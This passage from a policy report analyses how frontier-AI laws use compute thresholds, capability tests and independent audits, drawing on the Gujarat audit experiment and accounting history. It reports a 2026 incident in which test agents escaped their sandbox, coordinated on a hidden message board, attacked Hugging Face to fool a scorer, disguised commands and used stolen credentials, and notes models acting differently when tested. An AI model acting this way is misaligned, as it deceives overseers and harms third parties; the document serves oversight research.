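Since Hooker wrote, researchers have better estimated how quickly developers learn to do more with less compute, but their estimates still differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. His figure is less directly relevant to training thresholds because his main source measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

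Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Then they looked at families of models that Meta had built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, to see how much ability extra compute buys. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Across leading models from all companies, ability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving is therefore:

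e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 figure comes from only three families of four models each. Analyzed separately, the families imply 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold savings per year, and the full uncertainty range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family that gives 20-fold savings but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to produce in late 2026. If the requirement falls threefold each year, then in two years it will be:

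10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

At sixfold a year, it will be:

10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

The cost falls even faster because computing also gets cheaper. The last column below starts from about $17.5 million, the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at the end of 2028 based on Heim and Koessler's prices.

| Yearly saving | Operations needed in late 2028 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | Computing cost in late 2028 |
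|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years | $2.8 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | $1.9 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years | $0.5 million |

At any of these rates, the American threshold would not cover a new model with this ability in 2028. The European threshold would still cover it at the two slower rates, but not at the fastest.

The calculation assumes that savings are the same at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares its measurements with an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, it finds that the gain over the decade might be 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. If savings shrink as models get smaller, the required compute will fall more slowly than in the table. But 10^16 is many orders of magnitude below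 the sizes that matter here, and Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test whether the rate changes with scale.

The calculation also assumes steady progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Another change that large might or might not happen within two years.

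Finally, the estimates describe general ability, and a particular dangerous ability might not follow the average. The cost of building a model that can help attack software could fall quickly if good training data is plentiful, while building one that can help with a laboratory procedure might depend on data that few developers have.

Even so, a compute threshold is better at catching the first model with a dangerous ability than later ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so these models are moving further above 10^26 operations. If a new danger first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, the law will cover that model. At the rates in the table, smaller developers could reproduce the ability with less than 10^26 operations 1.3 to 2.5 years later. Regulators would have that long to learn about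 the danger and decide whether to extend the law.

### Shortcuts around the count

A developer can use *distillation* instead of waiting for better methods. A large "teacher" model produces answers, and a smaller "student" model trains on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate, so a dangerous model could need less compute than the table implies.

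A company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, although the student model it trains on the teacher's answers may not count as a frontier model. The gap is bigger when a different company buys access to the teacher and trains a student on its answers. That company might use only 5 × 10^24 operations and have no obligations under American law. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this approach may not avoid regulation in Europe, where officials can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

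Training compute thresholds also leave out the compute spent when someone uses a model. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce hundreds of answers and select the best. Ho and colleagues gave OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini a score of 2.16 at its high setting and the much larger GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09. The difference is too small to prove that o1-mini was better overall, but a law based only on training compute would treat GPT-4.5 as much more capable.

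*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that adding compute when a model is used could break the approach of regulating by training compute. It also says that extra compute stops helping at some point unless researchers find better ways to use it, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. Counting this compute toward the legal total wouldn't work well, because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. A more practical fix might be to keep the 10^26 threshold and also cover some systems above a lower one.

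### How many models the threshold will catch

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The first model above that threshold in its data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

To make the projection, Epoch AI first estimated the compute used in each year's largest training run from chip spending, performance per dollar, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year and leads to a $200 billion computing cluster in 2030. Epoch AI then estimated how many models companies would release and assumed that their training compute, relative to the largest run, would follow roughly the same distribution as since 2010. Finally, it counted the models above each threshold.

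| Scenario | Main assumptions for 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Largest cluster costs $30 billion; 3 models a year near the frontier | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | Largest cluster costs $200 billion; 11 models a year near the frontier | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | Largest cluster costs $1 trillion; 56 models a year near the frontier | About 80 | 528 |

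Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would delay growth in the number of covered models by about a year. In the median scenario, more than 100 models would still be above the threshold by 2030.

These numbers may undercount the models that the laws cover. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations, and it counts a model and its later versions once. Its data treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 builds on V3. The American laws require a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, so one entry in the forecast could require several reports. But there will be fewer companies than models, and the states' revenue test will exempt some of those companies from the most expensive duties.

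The forecast also doesn't show that the 200 models above the threshold will be harmless. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^26 operations at the start of 2030 will be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 at the start of 2027. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, the equivalent is 2.2 × 10^28. Models just above the threshold will be ordinary by 2030, even though they would be extraordinary today. Whether they are harmless will depend on how much society's defences have improved by then. A legislature that raises the threshold merely because too many companies have crossed it could exempt models that it would have found alarming three years earlier.

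### Whether outsiders can check the count

It is getting harder to tell which models are above the threshold. Epoch AI had training-compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, and it says frontier developers have tended to publish fewer details since. According to the legal briefing that cites Epoch's projection, only a handful of models had crossed 10^26 by the time Illinois acted. That seems closer to the conservative scenario than the median one, but outsiders can't be sure without the companies' figures.

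When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute directly, researchers can look at how well the model performs. To find models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched for those that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest model known to have passed that level, then estimated their compute.

Estimating training compute from a model's test scores is a sensible way to list candidates, but it is weak evidence for enforcing a compute threshold. A distilled model might score well after a small training run and appear to have crossed the threshold. The method also can't be used to measure how well compute predicts ability, because it assumes that relationship from the start. For a closed model, the developer's own records and its cloud provider's bills are much better evidence, but outside researchers normally see neither. The state laws don't help much, since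 they don't require transparency reports to include a compute total.

### How a capability test misses a dangerous model

Testers can run a capability test without knowing how much compute went into a model, but the result depends on how hard they try. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often vary with the wording of the question, the software around the model and how much compute the model can use to answer. Developers often test a model in one setup and sell it in another. Someone who connects the model to better tools may find abilities the original testers missed.

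Even the number of attempts can change the answer. Imagine a model that succeeds in breaking into a test network 2% of the time. An evaluator who gives it 20 tries has a 67% chance of seeing no success at all:

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

Even if a model usually fails at a harmful task, a criminal who can run it 500 times can be almost certain to succeed at least once. This matters most when failed attempts take little effort and success is easy to recognize, as when a program tests whether an attack works on a copy of some software. Someone who is growing a pathogen can't easily make 500 attempts, and may not know which one worked. So an evaluator needs many more attempts for some dangers than for others, and a failed test is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model was given.

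A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Raman and colleagues include deception during evaluations among their case studies and treat it as a risk that cuts across the others, because it could hide any of them. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but if a model holds back whenever it detects a test, even 10,000 runs would underestimate what it can do. Evaluators would need tests that look like ordinary use, or evidence from outside the test, such as records of what the model does once deployed.

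*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the primary threshold because they can't cover every danger. A compute threshold doesn't reveal unexpected dangers either, but a developer whose model crosses it must report serious incidents.

### Problems with the tests themselves

Benchmarks are most informative when they are neither too easy nor too hard. Ho and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped curve:

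score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues rate OpenAI's o3-mini at 2.29 and GPT-5 at 2.65, both on their high settings. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 1.6 and a slope of 5, the two models would score about 97% and 99%. On one with a difficulty of 2.5 and the same slope, they would score about 26% and 68%. A legislature that wrote the easier benchmark into law could hardly tell the two models apart. If 3% of that benchmark's answer key were also wrong, the apparent difference could disappear. Ho and colleagues report that some real benchmarks have high error rates, and that many become too easy within months or years of their release.

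A model can also score high because it saw the answers during training, as OpenAI feared with Astra's ExploitBench result. A regulator that relied on a published benchmark would need to keep replacing the questions.

General scores can also miss a specialised danger, because a model that is unremarkable on average could still be unusually good at finding software flaws. In the data that Ho and colleagues collected, some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse on one that used images. Such uneven ability is a reason to test for particular dangers, although each extra test adds to the cost.

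Ho and colleagues also tested how often their method for detecting acceleration in AI progress from benchmark scores raises false alarms. In artificial data where the speed of progress suddenly doubled, the method detected the change within two to three months when noise was moderate. In data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The researchers recommend using the method only to decide what to investigate.

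### From a test score to real harm

A model that answers difficult questions about growing viruses better than most biologists might help a novice a lot in a laboratory, or the novice might still fail because the hard part is handling the equipment. The direct way to find out is to run a laboratory trial in which only half the novices can use the model.

Such a trial needs many people when most novices fail. If 5% succeed without the model and 10% succeed with it, researchers need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 75 in each group, the chance is about 20%. A small trial could therefore miss a model that doubles novices' success rate. The written test could make the opposite error and flag a model that helps nobody.

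Similar uncertainty affects tests of whether AI can do the work of AI researchers. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Using METR's data, Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans can still do. The figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 73%, depending on how research work divides between short and long tasks.

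Estimates of when a model will cross a threshold also depend on the period a regulator looks at. Tadepalli reports that the frontier horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. If a law set a threshold at a 40-hour horizon and the best model was at 10 hours, a model would cross it in 392 days on the longer trend but in only 262 on the recent one. A yearly test would come in time on the longer trend but too late on the recent one.

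Even an accurate time horizon wouldn't show whether AI research could start to accelerate itself without extra chips or people. In Tadepalli's model, this requires AI to take over research tasks quickly and also to become cheaper to run quickly. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he stresses that this is not the probability that it will happen. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes more efficient, and a similar quantity makes compute thresholds hard to set. A law that tracked only what models can do would miss how quickly they become cheaper to run, which is the condition more likely to fail.

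Raman and colleagues conclude that capability tests don't necessarily replace estimates of risk. A cutoff score still implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but doesn't state it. If a regulator restricts only models that raise novices' success rate by ten points or more, it has accepted an increase of nine, whether or not anyone has estimated how many more attacks that would allow.

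### A compute filter followed by capability tests

Heim and Koessler, and Koessler and colleagues, favour a two-stage design. It is good at excluding harmless models but worse at identifying dangerous ones, because either stage can miss them.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Of 1,000 new models, 40 are dangerous. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations selects 110 models, including 30 of the dangerous ones. A lower threshold selects 295, including 35 of the dangerous ones. The capability tests identify 80% of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones.

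| Design | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 threshold alone | 30 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Capability tests for every model | 32 | 8 | 96 | 1,000 |
| 10^26 threshold, then tests | 24 | 16 | 8 | 110 |
| Lower threshold, then tests | 28 | 12 | 26 | 295 |

Adding a capability test to the 10^26 threshold cuts the number of harmless models caught from 80 to 8 but raises the number of dangerous models missed from 10 to 16. That would be a bad trade if passing the test freed a developer from every duty, but it would be a better one if the test decided only who needs expensive safeguards and all 110 developers still had to report incidents and protect their models' weights. The six dangerous models that pass the test would then remain under some supervision.

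The other ten would have no supervision. They might be distilled models, specialised models, or models that become dangerous only when run with a lot of compute. Lowering the threshold covers five of them but requires 185 more tests. That could be worthwhile if most of those tests are cheap benchmarks.

A law could also include a way to find models that the filter missed. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would catch a popular small model, but only after its release. The European Commission can designate individual models, but in practice it can also do so only after release.

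The timing of tests also matters for models above the threshold, because a developer can fine-tune a model soon after it passes. The law would have to specify which later changes require a new test, and usually only the developer would know it had made them.

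## Whether auditors can detect unsafe practice

If a developer changes a model after its safety tests and doesn't repeat them, the public will probably find out only if an auditor discovers it. The auditor would need the skill to recognise the problem, a standard to judge it by, access to the developer's evidence, and enough independence to report it. Nobody has yet carried out a compulsory audit of a frontier developer, so the evidence on whether auditors can detect unsafe practice comes from voluntary reviews and from compulsory audits in other industries.

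### Who could do the work

Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, for outside evaluation, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Apollo Research has six people on its four-month study of OpenAI, as thezvi reports, and METR has six at Anthropic. With teams of that size, auditing ten developers at once would take 60 specialists. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

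Auditors' budgets are small too. AVERI, the non-profit that promotes frontier audits, had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to support 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days when they reviewed one incident this summer. OpenAI provided the models free, but an auditor that had to pay would have spent about 3% of AVERI's $13 million target on computing alone.

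The skills are also hard to assemble. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Krywko's September 2026 report for Scientific American, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes him as saying that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". Carnegie's November report *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, likewise concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

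The shortage matters less for a compliance audit than for an adequacy assessment. Any large accounting firm can check whether an executive signed a safety review before a release, but far fewer people can judge whether the review was sound. Illinois may therefore find enough auditors while the federal bill's independent verification organizations (IVOs) struggle to hire. But a firm without specialists can miss problems even in a compliance audit. If a model failed 200 hacking tasks in two seconds each, an accountant reading the records might note that the company ran all 200, while a specialist would suspect that the testing software had crashed.

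Specialists also have trouble testing AI models. Alex Mallen of Redwood says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything outside the test. Krywko describes an August study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI laboratory. An auditor working from a developer's office could get similarly cautious answers.

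### What "generally accepted" can mean

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording. In accounting, the phrase refers to rules that professional bodies have published on how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the result. Those rules would help a frontier auditor choose a sample of release decisions and document her findings, but they wouldn't cover what makes a weapons test competent.

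Accountants also audit things other than accounts, such as a company's reported carbon emissions. The main international standard for that work, ISAE 3000, requires "suitable criteria", which must be clear enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. In a compliance audit, many of the criteria come from the developer's own safety plan. A plan that promises "a trial with 100 volunteers before every release" is easier to audit than one that promises "appropriate testing", because almost any test would satisfy the second promise.

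This gives developers a reason to write vague plans. A company that makes 50 precise promises and breaks two will have to explain the deviations, while a competitor that makes ten vague promises may get a clean report despite weaker safety practices. An auditor could object that a vague plan doesn't really describe the company's approach, as the Illinois act requires. She would have a stronger argument if the state had said how much detail it expects.

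Auditors have no established practice to follow. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give evaluators confidential access under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI inside an organisation, has its own auditors, but it doesn't specify how to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk. The first Illinois auditors, whom the developers will choose, may therefore set the standard by how they conduct their audits in 2028.

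Several groups are trying to write better audit standards before then. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws, one on standards for independent verification organizations and one creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked an expert group to report in November on whether the state should define an adequate audit. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards, including full editorial control for the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities, and government approval of the oversight body's standards.

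The federal bill sets minimum requirements for IVO assessments, but the yearly compliance audits have no equivalent. An official standard could do harm if auditors treated it as the most they should check. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed under a legal requirement tend to do the minimum. That is a reason to let auditors go beyond the standard, but without one they would have even less to hold a reluctant client to.

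### What METR and Redwood could check

The Hugging Face attack led to the most detailed public account so far of what outsiders can learn inside a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which were impossible. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

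OpenAI then invited in two METR researchers and one from Redwood. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI asked them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data that they had pointed out, so they had six days in all. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list what they received:

- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with the agents' written reasoning;
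- 1.2 million entries from a hidden message board that the agents had set up;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- free use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the material.

With this, the reviewers reconstructed most of the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The reviewers also found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts, where an agent had disguised the command it was running.

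The extra visits let the reviewers correct a mistake. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and after reading them the reviewers thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. They learned that it was the name of an agent only on the third visit, when they had nearly all the relevant transcripts.

There was still a lot the reviewers couldn't check. They and OpenAI had agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would help. How the behaviour arose in training was also out of scope. OpenAI had locked away the main model involved, so nobody could question it or rerun the events. The reviewers also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the records, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system hosting the message board by July 19, and OpenAI didn't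 copy the board until July 20. The reviewers thought any tampering was unlikely to have changed much.

The other obstacle was the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, the transcripts would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The reviewers had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The AI analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second one suggested that the first had overstated the problem, on the grounds that the other agents had approved the plan. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s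 bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private report had more than 100. The reviewers say they lost nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

### Why a yearly audit is harder

The METR and Redwood team knew that something had gone wrong, and roughly when. OpenAI could find most of the relevant transcripts by searching for the name of the message board. An auditor on a yearly visit would start without a victim, a date or a search term, and would have to choose a few parts of the year's work to check. If an auditor had visited OpenAI in June 2026, she could easily have sampled a thousand agent transcripts from some other project and found nothing.

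She might have done better by talking to people. Several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May. If any of them already knew this in June, one interview could have been more useful than the thousand transcripts. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", so it is a weakness that the Illinois act mentions materials but not staff.

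Interviews help only if staff feel free to talk and the auditor can use what they say. Two of the three researchers OpenAI recently dismissed believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them wrote in an X post, reported by CNBC, that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. In its current study of OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so.

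A yearly audit also has to cover questions that the Hugging Face review left out, such as whether the developer followed its own security and incident response procedures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, covering how training caused the behaviour and whether the fixes address it, could take weeks or months. The review established what the agents had done in only six days, but it provides little evidence of whether outsiders can judge a company's controls in the time that a developer is willing to pay for.

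The more encouraging case is a three-week pilot reported in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood had deep access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff and found flaws in its monitoring system, though they didn't verify the fixes. This was closer to a routine inspection, and the researchers found the flaws before anyone was harmed by them. But they examined only one system, and each organisation sent only one person. This suggests that a yearly auditor would do better to study a few controls closely than to skim everything the company does.

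### When the company picks and pays

An Illinois auditor who reports a serious deviation gives the attorney general evidence against her own client, who can hire someone else the next year. If she plays the problem down, she keeps the work, and the act has no penalty for auditors who understate problems. Even an honest auditor might be influenced by this and accept a weak explanation for a missing record, or describe a borderline deviation as minor.

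Removing the fee helps, but the auditor still depends on the company for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review apart from free use of OpenAI's models. The reviewers write that they were nevertheless conscious that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

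Evaluators embedded in a company may also come to see it as their colleagues there do. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, tells Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside the staff is a recipe for this "cultural capture". But working alongside staff also helps evaluators hear about problems that nobody wrote down. A mixed team could keep some of that benefit by having one group work inside the company and a second group, which has never met the company's staff, review the first group's conclusions from outside.

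### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Gujarat had required many polluting plants to undergo yearly environmental audits since the 1990s. The state approved the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to keep the existing system and the rest to use the new one.

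In the other half, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

The old system turned out to be close to worthless. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of the plants were over the legal limit. The independent measurements put the figure at 59%. In a group of 100 such plants, auditors would pass 93, and at least 52 of those would be over the limit:

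52 ÷ 93 ≈ 56%

A plant that had passed its audit had at least a 56% chance of breaking the limit, compared with 59% for a plant picked at random, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the audit.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports were therefore due mostly to incentives, since the same auditors could take accurate readings when they had reason to.

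Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show precisely how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted central payment without the repeat measurements might get a much smaller effect. Frontier AI is also harder to audit. Another technician can repeat a chimney reading the next week and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no comparable reading or limit for judging whether a company has "substantially complied". Gujarat also had hundreds of plants. With five or six AI developers and perhaps four qualified audit teams, random assignment would keep producing the same pairs and would sometimes send evaluators to a company that already funds their research.

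A second team could check parts of a frontier audit by rerunning a random tenth of the safety tests that the auditor accepted, or by reviewing three out of thirty release decisions. The auditor wouldn't know in advance which ones would be checked. This would expose an auditor who signed off on tests that never took place, but it wouldn't settle whether the safety plan was any good.

### What platform and company audits add

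The EU's Digital Services Act requires a more similar kind of audit. Each very large online platform must hire an independent auditor every year, at its own expense, to check whether it has met its duties, including those to assess and reduce risks to society. The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, must promise not to in the following year, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row.

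These auditors have been willing to fault their clients, and their first reports, published in late 2024, included negative conclusions on particular duties at several platforms. But vague duties caused problems, such as the requirement that measures against risks be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The European Commission's audit rules have platforms give auditors the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. Without an outside benchmark, an auditor can end up testing a platform against one the platform wrote. Auditing a frontier safety plan has the same basic difficulty.

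It is hard to tell how many breaches the auditors missed, because nobody systematically repeats their work as the Gujarat researchers did. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, is of little help in estimating the number. It concerned X's verification badges, advertising records and treatment of researchers, and the Commission had opened the investigation before the first audits were due.

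Accounting has the longest record, including some serious failures. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while Enron hid debts in outside partnerships. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year. The act stopped auditors of public companies from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, made an independent committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the partner in charge of each audit to change every five years. It also set up a board to inspect audit firms, which Brundage and colleagues take as their model.

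Companies still pay their own financial auditors, and inspectors still find many deficient audits. In 2023, 46% of the audits they examined had at least one deficiency in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose some audits for their higher risk, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were false. But if financial auditors with a century of shared standards so often gather too little evidence, frontier AI auditors will too, and someone needs to check their work.

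### How the Illinois and federal rules measure up

The table sets the weaknesses that these cases reveal against the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Known weakness | Illinois auditors | Federal compliance auditors | Federal IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor owns part of the client, or its pay depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Regulations must set conflict rules |
| Client chooses the auditor | Remains | Remains | Remains, but only licensed IVOs qualify |
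| Client pays the auditor | Remains | Remains | Remains, with disclosure of funding |
| Nobody repeats the auditor's work | Remains | Remains | Under Secretary can order a repeat |
| No settled standard | Remains | Mostly remains | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements |
| No clear right to interview staff | Remains | Addressed | Addressed |
| Too few qualified auditors | Remains | Remains | Congress's auditors report on it every year |

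The Illinois rules against shared ownership and payment by result address the crudest conflicts of interest, but the main problem in Gujarat was that auditors wanted to be hired again. The rules also leave "financial interest" undefined, so they might not have stopped Andersen from earning more from consulting than from its audit. Illinois could fix this by listing the services auditors may not sell to companies they audit, limiting how long a company can keep the same auditor, and requiring independent directors to choose the auditor. The companies that signed the White House accord have already promised that an independent board committee will receive their audit reports, so having that committee choose the auditor wouldn't be a large step.

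**Licensing.** Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO would have to be independent of the AI industry to get and keep a licence. An IVO that earned all its income from three AI developers would have trouble passing a strict reading of this test, but a loose reading would only require it to show that no developer owned it. The Under Secretary would probably have to read the test loosely, at least at first, to license anyone. Gujarat also approved its auditors, and they still misreported, so a licence is useful mainly if officials check the holder's work afterwards.

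Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and could see the unredacted report and the material behind it. This comes closest to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill lets the Under Secretary decide when a repeat is necessary. An IVO would have more reason to be careful if it knew that another IVO would redo a random part of its work every year. The Under Secretary could probably make that a policy without new legislation, as long as there was a second IVO to do the work.

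**Funding disclosure.** The bill's disclosure rule would show, for instance, whether a developer's employees had donated to a non-profit IVO, just as employees of leading AI companies have donated to AVERI. But disclosure works only if somebody acts on it. Months before it collapsed, Enron told its shareholders how much it had paid its auditor, Andersen.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report yearly on the IVO market and could recommend changes to Congress but not impose them. The first report would be due one year after the bill became law, before any developer had to hire an IVO, so it would describe a market with few or no completed assessments. The GAO also wouldn't have to study the compliance auditors, who would have more clients and fewer rules than IVOs.

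Under all of these provisions, developers would still pay their own auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The Under Secretary might struggle to create a pool by regulation, because the bill requires each developer to "retain" its own IVO. Congress could create one by charging large developers an audit fee, as the bill already does for registration, and letting officials assign the auditor.

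A pool would make it safer for auditors to be strict, since the company under audit couldn't take away their next contract. It wouldn't increase the supply of auditors or establish what good practice is. It would also let an administration assign a lenient auditor to a company it favoured. Random assignment would guard against that once there were enough qualified teams to choose from.

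## What compliance costs and who bears it

There seems to be no sound published estimate of what an audit costs, which officials would need before charging developers an audit fee. The Illinois General Assembly put no figure in its act, and no frontier developer has yet bought a mandatory audit. Most published numbers measure something else, such as what a state will spend on enforcement or what the economy might gain if Congress overrode every state AI law.

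### What a developer pays for

Much of the work isn't new to the largest developers. The table separates what they already do from what the laws add.

| Cost | What the largest developers already do | What the laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write and publish one | Ten compulsory subjects, a yearly review, public reasons for changes, and fines for breaking the plan |
| Model evaluations | Run their own tests and bring in some outsiders | Published summaries of the results; the states don't require any particular test |
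| Security of model weights | Protect them for commercial reasons | A published description, with no minimum standard |
| Incident reporting | Investigate incidents internally | Staff who can recognise an incident and report it within 72 hours, or 15 days in California |
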